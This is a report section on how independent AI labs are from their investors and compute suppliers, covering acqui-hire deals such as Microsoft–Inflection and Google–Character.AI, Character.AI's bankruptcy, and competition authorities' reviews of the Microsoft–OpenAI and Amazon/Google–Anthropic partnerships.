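Elon Musk's xAI went further than any of these labs towards owning its computing power. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis, called Colossus, in about four months and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia chips. No cloud company could stop it from training or releasing a model. But xAI's sales covered little of the cost, and it repeatedly needed outside money. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought the lab for shares worth about $250 billion. SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic, so it decides how to divide capacity between its own models and a competitor's. The purchase may have changed few decisions about the models, since Musk was in charge before and after it, but xAI no longer has its own shareholders or any way to leave SpaceX.

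### Small stakes, small orders

The ratings below apply to late 2026. "Probably" means that the companies have published too little to be sure.

| Dimension | Mistral | Cohere | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and board rights | Weak | Probably moderate | Probably moderate | Probably weak |
| Compute sourcing | Moderate | Probably weak | Moderate | Probably moderate |
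| Intellectual-property rights | Weak | Probably weak | Probably moderate | Probably weak |
| Revenue sharing | Probably weak | Probably weak | No revenue | Probably weak |
| Distribution | Weak | Weak | No product | Probably weak |
| Exit options | Probably moderate | Moderate | Unknown | Unknown |

Cohere's equity rating is higher than Mistral's because Schwarz owns an unknown number of Cohere's shares and is also a supplier. Cohere's compute rating would rise to moderate if StackIT began providing most of its capacity. SSI depends on Nvidia about as much as any lab here, but its compute constraint is only moderate because it could survive for months without new chips.

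The table mostly supports the view that small labs are more independent. No supplier has a known veto over any of the four, whereas Microsoft had one over OpenAI because it had provided most of the funding. Mistral and Cohere spread their fundraising over many investors, so each investor had less bargaining power.

But they could do this partly because they needed so little computing power. Mistral runs 44 megawatts, while OpenAI has ordered up to 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle alone. If Mistral builds a gigawatt, it will have to raise at least five times as much as it did in its record funding round. Fewer investors can provide that much, and they will probably expect more in return.

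A small lab would not necessarily stop immediately if one supplier cut it off. Mistral owns many of its chips, Cohere's customers often own theirs, and SSI has no service to interrupt. Thinking Machines is harder to judge because it has published little about where its current computing power comes from.

The claim is much more convincing about growth. All four labs need Nvidia far more than Nvidia needs them. Even if Mistral's whole $830 million loan had gone to Nvidia, it would have been less than 1% of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could supply such a lab last and lose almost no revenue, and the lab would fall behind its competitors without any breach of contract.

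Nvidia has one good reason not to do this. A lab that builds on Google's or Amazon's chips buys fewer of Nvidia's. Small labs that stay on Nvidia's hardware, or move to it as SSI did, are therefore worth more to Nvidia than their current orders alone. This gives the labs some bargaining power as long as Google and Amazon have chips to offer them.

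## Inflection, Adept and Character.AI: labs whose staff went to a larger company

In 2024, most of Inflection's leaders went to Microsoft, most of Adept's to Amazon and most of Character.AI's to Google. The larger companies made hiring and licensing deals with the labs instead of buying them. In 2025, Safe Superintelligence turned down an offer from Meta and lost one of its founders.

### Inflection and Microsoft

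Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its free chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023 and was meant to be friendlier than its competitors. The lab raised $1.3 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, and GZERO Media put its value at $4 billion.

Microsoft had already invested in Inflection, given it a line of credit and become its cloud provider, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft's Inflection AI Staff Hiring*. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board. But Inflection did not depend on Microsoft alone for chips. It had worked with Nvidia and CoreWeave on its own cluster, which it called one of the largest in the world.

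On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other Inflection staff, who together made up almost the whole team of about 70. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives the fullest account of the terms, although the published version leaves out most of the sums.

Microsoft got a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's existing technology, so Inflection still owned its models and could license them to others. Inflection and its shareholders agreed not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. The Decoder reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the agreement not to sue. Microsoft also increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how the lab could spend it. Some of the departing engineers agreed to help Inflection for a while, because it had too few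 people left who knew how its systems worked.

Inflection used the licence fee to pay its investors. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reports a return of 1.5 times their money. The fee could not have paid every investor at that rate, because Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and $650 million would cover only $433 million of investment. Fast Company Middle East reports that first-round investors were promised $1.50 per dollar. Even repaying the $1.3 billion without a profit would have taken twice the fee, so Inflection probably also used unspent cash or left out a few backers, such as Microsoft.

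The deal, including pay for the people who moved, probably cost Microsoft more than $1 billion, according to a source quoted by Fast Company Middle East. Suleyman's package included Microsoft shares that he would receive over ten years.

The remaining company appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power, and let them export their conversations. It has published little about how the new business has done, so its position in 2026 is unclear.

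### Adept and Amazon

Adept's founders came from OpenAI and Google and wanted to build AI agents that could operate office software. Investors put in $414 million, most of it in a March 2023 round that valued the lab at at least $1 billion. Oracle named Adept as a cloud customer that year.

Microsoft owned shares in Adept, and Fortune (2024) reported in June that the two companies were in talks about a deal, possibly one like Inflection's. Ten days later Adept announced that its leaders were going to Amazon, which had no known stake in Adept and was not known to supply its computing power.

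Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders. About two-thirds of the staff moved in total, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's models, datasets and other technology. In a memo published by GeekWire, the Amazon executive Rohit Prasad told employees that the licence would speed up Amazon's work on agents that automate software tasks.

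*Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the investors roughly recovered their $414 million and that Adept received about $25 million. Adept's ownership did not change. The company kept a third of its employees, appointed a new chief executive and said it would focus on agents. But $25 million is about 6% of what the original team had raised, far too little to train frontier models. There is little public information about what Adept has done since, or whether it still has a product in 2026.

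Amazon also lost people it had hired from Adept. Luan ran its AGI lab in San Francisco until February 2026, when he left to start something new. *Head of Amazon's AGI lab is leaving in latest exit* (Bishop, 2026) describes him as the latest of the Adept group to go. If a lab's founders leave, a company that bought the lab's shares still owns its technology, but a company that made a hiring-and-licensing deal has only a licence to technology that is becoming outdated. This is probably why Microsoft spread Suleyman's shares over ten years.

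### Character.AI and Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. The company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). It began using Google's cloud, including Google's TPU chips, in 2023, but there is no public sign that Google owned any of its shares.

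In August 2024 Google rehired both founders of Character.AI and took about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Noam Shazeer was a particularly valuable hire because he had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Fortune (2026) reports that he was one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models by January 2026, and puts the deal at $2.7 billion.

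Google received a one-time, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors got $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. That price valued the entire company at about $2.5 billion. Google therefore paid roughly what it would have cost to buy Character.AI, but it did not take over the company or its users, and most of the staff stayed at Character.AI.

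Character.AI used the money from its Google deal to buy out its investors and gave ownership to its employees, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. It stopped training its own models from scratch and instead adapted openly available ones such as Meta's Llama. It still had 20 million monthly users and enough money to operate for 18 months.

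### How Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays Koebler's reporting on the finances that Character.AI's chief executive described in a court declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, a rate of about $166 million a year, which is more than it raised in 2023. Using open models and cheaper chips reduced the bill to about $7 million a month in 2026, but revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, even with advertising. With 20 million users, that would be about 27 cents per user each month.

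Character.AI also had large legal costs. Families had sued the company and Google over harm to teenagers, including suicides, and the two companies settled several of these cases in January 2026. But Koebler reports that, according to the court papers, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

Character.AI would have had even higher computing bills if it had kept training its own models, so the Google deal probably did not cause the bankruptcy by itself. But the deal may have made a rescue less likely. The investors had already taken their profit, so they had no stake to protect by putting in more money. Employees also left because they doubted the company would survive.

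In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer. Anand expected members of the technical team to follow him, according to *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026). Less than a month later Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Google's earlier deal had also combined hiring with a licence, at more than 100 times the price.

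A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the chatbot service itself with a bid of just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer plans to keep the service running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. In early December both sales still needed the court's approval. Together they would bring in about 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

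### Why the larger companies did not buy the labs

Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for most of what Inflection owned. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Inflection's chatbot (Pi), its users or its brand. Buying Inflection would have meant taking on all of these, along with any debts and lawsuits.

The staff were worth more than the shares because AI technology becomes outdated quickly. The CMA found that a model is unlikely to hold its value unless a capable team keeps developing it. The Decoder thought a $620 million fee was too much for models that could not match the best available, which suggests that much of it was for the people.

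Hiring was also fast. Microsoft announced its deal with Inflection 18 days after their letter of intent, which was dated 1 March 2024. In the United States, companies planning a purchase of this size must generally notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, or much longer if officials ask for more information. Job offers and non-exclusive licences generally do not require notice. All three licences were non-exclusive, which is consistent with the larger companies wanting to avoid this delay, but a company that mainly wants the staff has little need for an exclusive licence anyway.

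*Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* (Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes) reports that Microsoft did not want its deal with Inflection to be seen as an acquisition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it was a merger, but by then the staff had worked at Microsoft for more than five months.

Other companies soon copied the method. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such deals from early 2024 to the summer of 2025. In July 2025, for example, Google hired the top executives of the coding start-up Windsurf and paid $2.4 billion for a licence. Cognition, another coding company, then bought the rest of Windsurf.

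### Why share caps and missing votes give no protection

Limits on a company's shares or votes in a lab do not stop it from hiring the lab's staff. Amazon hired Adept's leaders with no known stake in Adept, and Microsoft, which was an investor, could not prevent it. In November 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire most of OpenAI's staff, although it had no vote on OpenAI's board.

A lab cannot force people to stay, and California, where all three labs were based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But the lab's board can refuse to license its technology and can threaten to sue if former employees use its secrets. Microsoft evidently took that risk seriously, because it made its job offers to Inflection's staff conditional on Inflection's promise not to sue. The board can therefore demand a high price, but once the leaders want to go, refusing a deal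 would leave it with a weakened company and no payment.

If a competitor hired five of Anthropic's seven founders, and they had to leave the company that holds their special share, the founders could lose their voting control without the competitor buying any stock.

Anthropic's size does more than its share structure to stop a larger company from hiring away its staff. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so money alone is unlikely to persuade them to leave. Hiring a smaller lab's staff costs much less. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, almost 40 times what it paid Inflection.

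### Pressure from a supplier or a shortage of money

In all three cases, there is stronger evidence that the lab gave up because it could not raise enough money or find enough customers than that a compute partner pushed it to.

| Lab | Larger company's earlier role | Evidence of pressure from a supplier | Evidence of too little money or too few customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Investor, lender and cloud provider | Weak | Strong, mainly on customers |
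| Adept | None known | None | Moderate, mainly on money |
| Character.AI | Cloud provider | None | Strong on money, despite many users |

Microsoft had the most ways to apply pressure at Inflection, because the lab owed it money and used its cloud. But no published document contains a threat to withhold money or cloud service. The CMA blacked out much of the explanation of why Inflection agreed to the deal, so pressure is hard to rule out completely.

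Inflection's lack of customers is much better documented. The CMA put Pi's share of British visits to chatbot websites at no more than 5% and found that Inflection had failed to build or keep its user base. None of the potential business customers saw a reason to prefer its models to more established ones. Microsoft had an interest in making Inflection look weak, since that would help the deal pass review, but the CMA also asked competitors and potential customers. Microsoft's earlier ties to Inflection probably explain why the team went to Microsoft, but not why the lab gave up.

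Adept is very unlikely to have faced pressure from a compute partner, because Amazon was not known to be one. When Adept announced the deal, it said that building its own general-purpose models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. This is plausible for a lab that had raised less than a third as much as Inflection, though it is also a polite way to explain the founders' departure. There is too little evidence to judge how well Adept's products were selling.

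Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said in an interview relayed by Capital Brief that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and was very hard to finance even for a large start-up. Google supplied some of Character.AI's computing power, but there is no public evidence that it threatened to stop. Investors more than doubled their money, so they are unlikely to have sold under pressure. Google's wish to have Shazeer back was probably as important as Character.AI's shortage of cash.

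Compute suppliers still had an advantage in these deals, even if they did not threaten anyone. The labs ran short of money largely because chips were so expensive, and the large cloud companies were among the few that could afford to hire whole research teams and give them enough chips to continue their work.

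## How competition authorities judged these partnerships

Competition authorities have read contracts and internal emails whose contents outsiders have mostly had to guess. But merger reviews address a narrower question than whether a lab is independent. Officials ask whether one company has gained enough control over another for the law to treat the deal as a merger, and then whether the deal would harm competition. A lab can therefore depend heavily on a partner even if their deal meets neither test.

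### How the FTC got its evidence

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the FTC's technology staff published a report on the partnerships in January 2025.

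The FTC staff studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The staff did not decide whether any partnership was illegal or harmed competition. To protect trade secrets, they removed the names from most of the confidential findings and attributed many terms to "at least one" partnership, so readers often can't tell which lab had accepted a particular restriction.

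Two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so anything the staff found in "multiple" partnerships must apply to at least one of those two.

### What the FTC staff found

The cloud companies held large stakes and had rights to some of the labs' revenue. At least one could consult with its lab's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that the companies used these rights to different degrees. Some of the five companies also recognised that a cloud company might one day buy its lab outright.

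The staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw their investment in a lab and the lab's commitment to spend on computing as linked. One cloud company had said publicly that the two were separate and handled by separate teams. In internal documents, one cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. This is good evidence of circular spending, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the link in its own files.

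The commitments were still fairly small. According to press reports the staff collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. By November 2026 Anthropic's minimum payments to Google were nearly four times what Google had invested, and its minimum payments to Amazon were about six times what Amazon had invested. In return, the labs received discounts on computing, some of them much larger than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised.

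The staff warned that spending commitments, exclusivity and technical barriers could make it harder for a lab to switch suppliers or use several. Since then, Anthropic has largely overcome the technical barriers but not the contractual ones.

The findings on intellectual property are harder to apply to a particular lab. Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, in certain cases with rights to test or sell it. So Amazon, Google or both had some such access at Anthropic. Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services, which is much weaker than a right to develop the model further, could account for this finding. However, one cloud company also had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. If that partner was Anthropic, rating the cloud company's intellectual-property rights as weak understates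 them.

Engineers can also carry knowledge between companies. Under at least one partnership, employees could join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology. Even if a contract keeps the model weights inside the lab, a visiting engineer can still learn how the lab trains its models.

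At least one cloud company also saw its lab's weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. None of the six dimensions covers this information sharing directly, but it affects bargaining over all of them. A supplier that knows how fast a lab is growing and how much computing it will need next year can judge fairly well how badly the lab needs the next contract.

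### The partial dissents and Khan's criticism

All five commissioners voted to let the staff issue the report, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak each dissented in part. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, rejected the section on the partnerships' possible effects, which covered access to chips and engineers, switching costs and sensitive information. She accepted that most of the rest gave the public a more detailed account than it had before. She also suggested studying whether contracts between these companies could lead to products that restrict free speech.

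Ferguson and Holyoak each wrote a statement and signed the other's. Their objections matter more for the warning about switching costs than for the findings on the contracts' terms, which commissioners from both parties were willing to publish.

Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, was more critical of the partnerships than the agency's staff were. In the FTC announcement, she said the partnerships could "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. The staff described these as areas to watch and said that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market.

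Anthropic's long-term minimum commitments to Google and Amazon partly support Khan's point about lock-in. But Anthropic has also added several other suppliers, which a lab tied to one partner could not have done.

The companies in these partnerships have consistently denied that the AI labs are controlled by their partners. After a British decision in November 2024, a spokesperson told the East Anglian Daily Times that Anthropic was "an independent company". Amazon told British officials that it had no material influence over Anthropic. Microsoft accepted that it had influence over OpenAI but denied having control.

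### Material influence and de facto control

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed five deals between 2024 and 2025. British law recognises three levels of control:

- *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy in a significant way, for example by blocking proposals.
- *De facto control* is the ability to decide that policy without owning a majority of the votes.
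- A *controlling interest* is outright legal control, usually through a majority of the votes.

The CMA can review a deal that gives a company any of these levels of control, or moves it from a lower level to a higher one. The deal must also be large enough. In 2024, either the target had to have more than £70 million of British sales, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product in Britain and the deal had to increase their share. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed and made public.

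A case can therefore end for reasons unrelated to a lab's independence.

| Deal | Decision | Influence or control | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | No merger to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft took over part of the business | Reviewed and cleared, because competition would not suffer |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Too small in Britain |
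| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No merger to review, and British sales too low |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Too late to review the influence, and no later rise to control |

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA found that Microsoft had a "high" level of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019.

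OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA blacked out the list. OpenAI had a reason to play down its dependence at first and a reason to stress it later, when it wanted better terms from Microsoft. The CMA also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on either account.

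Those documents showed that Microsoft's control of computing power let it put significant pressure on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI discussed collaborating with a software company that competed with Microsoft. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product using OpenAI's API. The published decision does not establish that Microsoft blocked the collaboration.

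Other evidence suggested that Microsoft's influence had limits. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, mostly from investors other than Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. Its non-profit board grew from four members to ten between December 2023 and January 2025.

The CMA also examined the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also played important parts, and Microsoft's view of the new directors was not decisive. The CMA's conclusion is stronger evidence than the court exhibits alone, because officials chose which documents to examine and had no stake in a lawsuit.

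The CMA said it reached its conclusion that Microsoft did not control OpenAI "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. The main one was Microsoft's decision in January 2025, six weeks before the ruling, to let OpenAI buy capacity elsewhere. It is unclear whether the CMA would have found control without that change.

The CMA formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' argument that government pressure to promote economic growth may have affected the result. The one-day inquiry is weak evidence for this, because the CMA had been collecting documents since December 2023. The new computing terms are enough to explain the decision, though they don't rule out political pressure.

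Timing was the weakest part of the process. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing Microsoft's original influence had passed, and the CMA could act only if that influence had since become control. It therefore never decided whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said explicitly that its ruling did not mean there were no concerns.

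### Two different answers on Anthropic

The CMA ended its reviews of both Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but it cleared only Google of having material influence.

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Anthropic had no more than £70 million of British sales and that the two companies did not reach a 25% share of any product, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. That was the more important question, because Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider at the time.

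In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA examined whether Google had material influence over Anthropic and found that it did not. Google had non-voting shares and no right to a board seat. It could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also had another large supplier, several ways to sell its models and a range of investors. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

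These facts support a weak rating for equity and board rights. The finding on supply is less useful now because Anthropic has come to depend more on Google's chips.

Anthropic would probably pass the size test today. If only 1% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from Britain, its British sales would be about $330 million. But officials could not reopen the old deals because of sales alone. They would need a new transaction that gave an investor more control.

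### Mistral's small stake and Inflection's staff

In its Mistral decision, the CMA explained that a supply contract could give the supplier material influence over a lab only if the lab depended on the supplier enough for the supplier to affect the lab's commercial policy. Signs of this would include exclusivity and limits on how the lab sells its technology. Mistral's contract with Microsoft did not create such dependence, and Microsoft's possible stake was below 1%.

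The CMA treated only one of the five cases, Inflection, as a merger. Microsoft had bought no shares, but the CMA decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business if they allowed the team's work to continue elsewhere. Inflection's team could carry on with its plans at Microsoft, so the deal met this test.

Because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, the CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products when it calculated the companies' share of British visits to chatbot websites. The combined share was above 25%, and ChatGPT presumably accounted for most of it.

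The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, put little competitive pressure on others. That was a reasonable judgement about competition, but it would not reassure someone who wanted Inflection to survive as an independent lab. A larger company can more easily absorb a lab's staff without breaking merger law when the lab is a weak competitor.

### Decisions in Brussels and Germany

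The European Union's merger rules require a lasting change of control, a higher standard than Britain's test of material influence. Stolton (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* that the European Commission would not open a formal investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, confirmed this in June 2024. But she warned that such partnerships must not "become a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence", according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Fortune (2024) reported that her officials were asking Microsoft's rivals whether its exclusivity clauses with OpenAI harmed competition. This question did not depend on who controlled OpenAI. Her officials were also examining attempts to take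 over companies by hiring their staff.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had much the same timing problem as the CMA. In November 2023 it found that OpenAI had done little business in Germany before that year. By the time OpenAI was large enough for merger review, Microsoft was already connected to it, and the connection had not deepened in a way that required the companies to notify the authority.

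A year later the Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it agreed with the CMA that hiring a company's staff could amount to a merger. The agreements on financing and technology were part of this finding, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That Microsoft's Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024). But Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review the deal.

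All these decisions are out of date in important respects. Even the most recent, on OpenAI, came before the company restructured and Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence.

### What merger law leaves out

Officials consider most of the six dimensions, but only as evidence of whether one company can influence or control another.

| Dimension | What officials look for | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
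| Equity and board rights | Votes, board seats, vetoes and rights to advise | How much a veto matters for one particular decision |
| Compute sourcing | Exclusivity and dependence on one supplier | Fixed bills owed to several suppliers at once |
| Intellectual-property rights | Exclusive licences and limits on sales | Whether a lab can withdraw an unsafe model |
| Revenue sharing | Links between the companies' interests | How much money the lab has left to take risks |
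| Distribution | Exclusive sales channels | Heavy sales through several marketplaces |
| Exit options | Changes in control | The cost of leaving |

The CMA accurately described Microsoft's vetoes at OpenAI as mostly typical investor protections, since investors often want a say before a company merges or dissolves. But OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft strongly constrained that decision even if it had little say in OpenAI's daily business.

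Anthropic's minimum spending commitments limit how much income it can afford to give up, but they do not let Amazon or Google choose its policy. A lab can sign a much larger contract with an existing partner without giving that partner a higher level of control, in which case competition authorities may have no merger to review.

The CMA accepts that a lab that sells through a cloud company's marketplace could come to depend on that company for its customers. But Anthropic sells through three competing marketplaces, so it can depend heavily on them together without any one owner having material influence over it.

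Officials recognise some forms of financial pressure, and British guidance gives the example of a lender that threatens to withdraw a loan unless a company changes its policy. But Google's funding for Anthropic can discourage a delay without any threat, because some of it depends on revenue targets.

Merger reviews also consider one partner at a time. The CMA thought Google was less likely to have influence over Anthropic because Anthropic's other investors might want different things. This reasoning is persuasive for a choice between Google's chips and Amazon's, but less so when Anthropic wants to delay releasing a profitable model, because nearly all its investors would lose money.

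### What only officials could see

Compulsory information requests still reveal contract terms that outsiders could not have inferred from the companies' behaviour. The CMA found, for example, that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 contracts let it appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit board. Microsoft never used this right, so its lack of a board seat in those years was partly its own choice. The 2023 contract did not include the right. The 2019 contract also made Microsoft solely responsible for selling new technology from the partnership, so OpenAI had even less control over distribution then than in 2023.

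Officials keep much of what they learn secret. In the OpenAI decision, the CMA redacted most of its examples of Microsoft's pressure, so readers can see how officials judged the evidence but cannot check much of it.

Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counter-offer within a set time. The CMA's full decision on Amazon and Anthropic leaves out this right, but a separate CMA summary includes it. The right is weaker than a right of first refusal because Anthropic could still turn Amazon down. If it survived Anthropic's listing, it could discourage other bidders, which supports a moderate rating for exit options.
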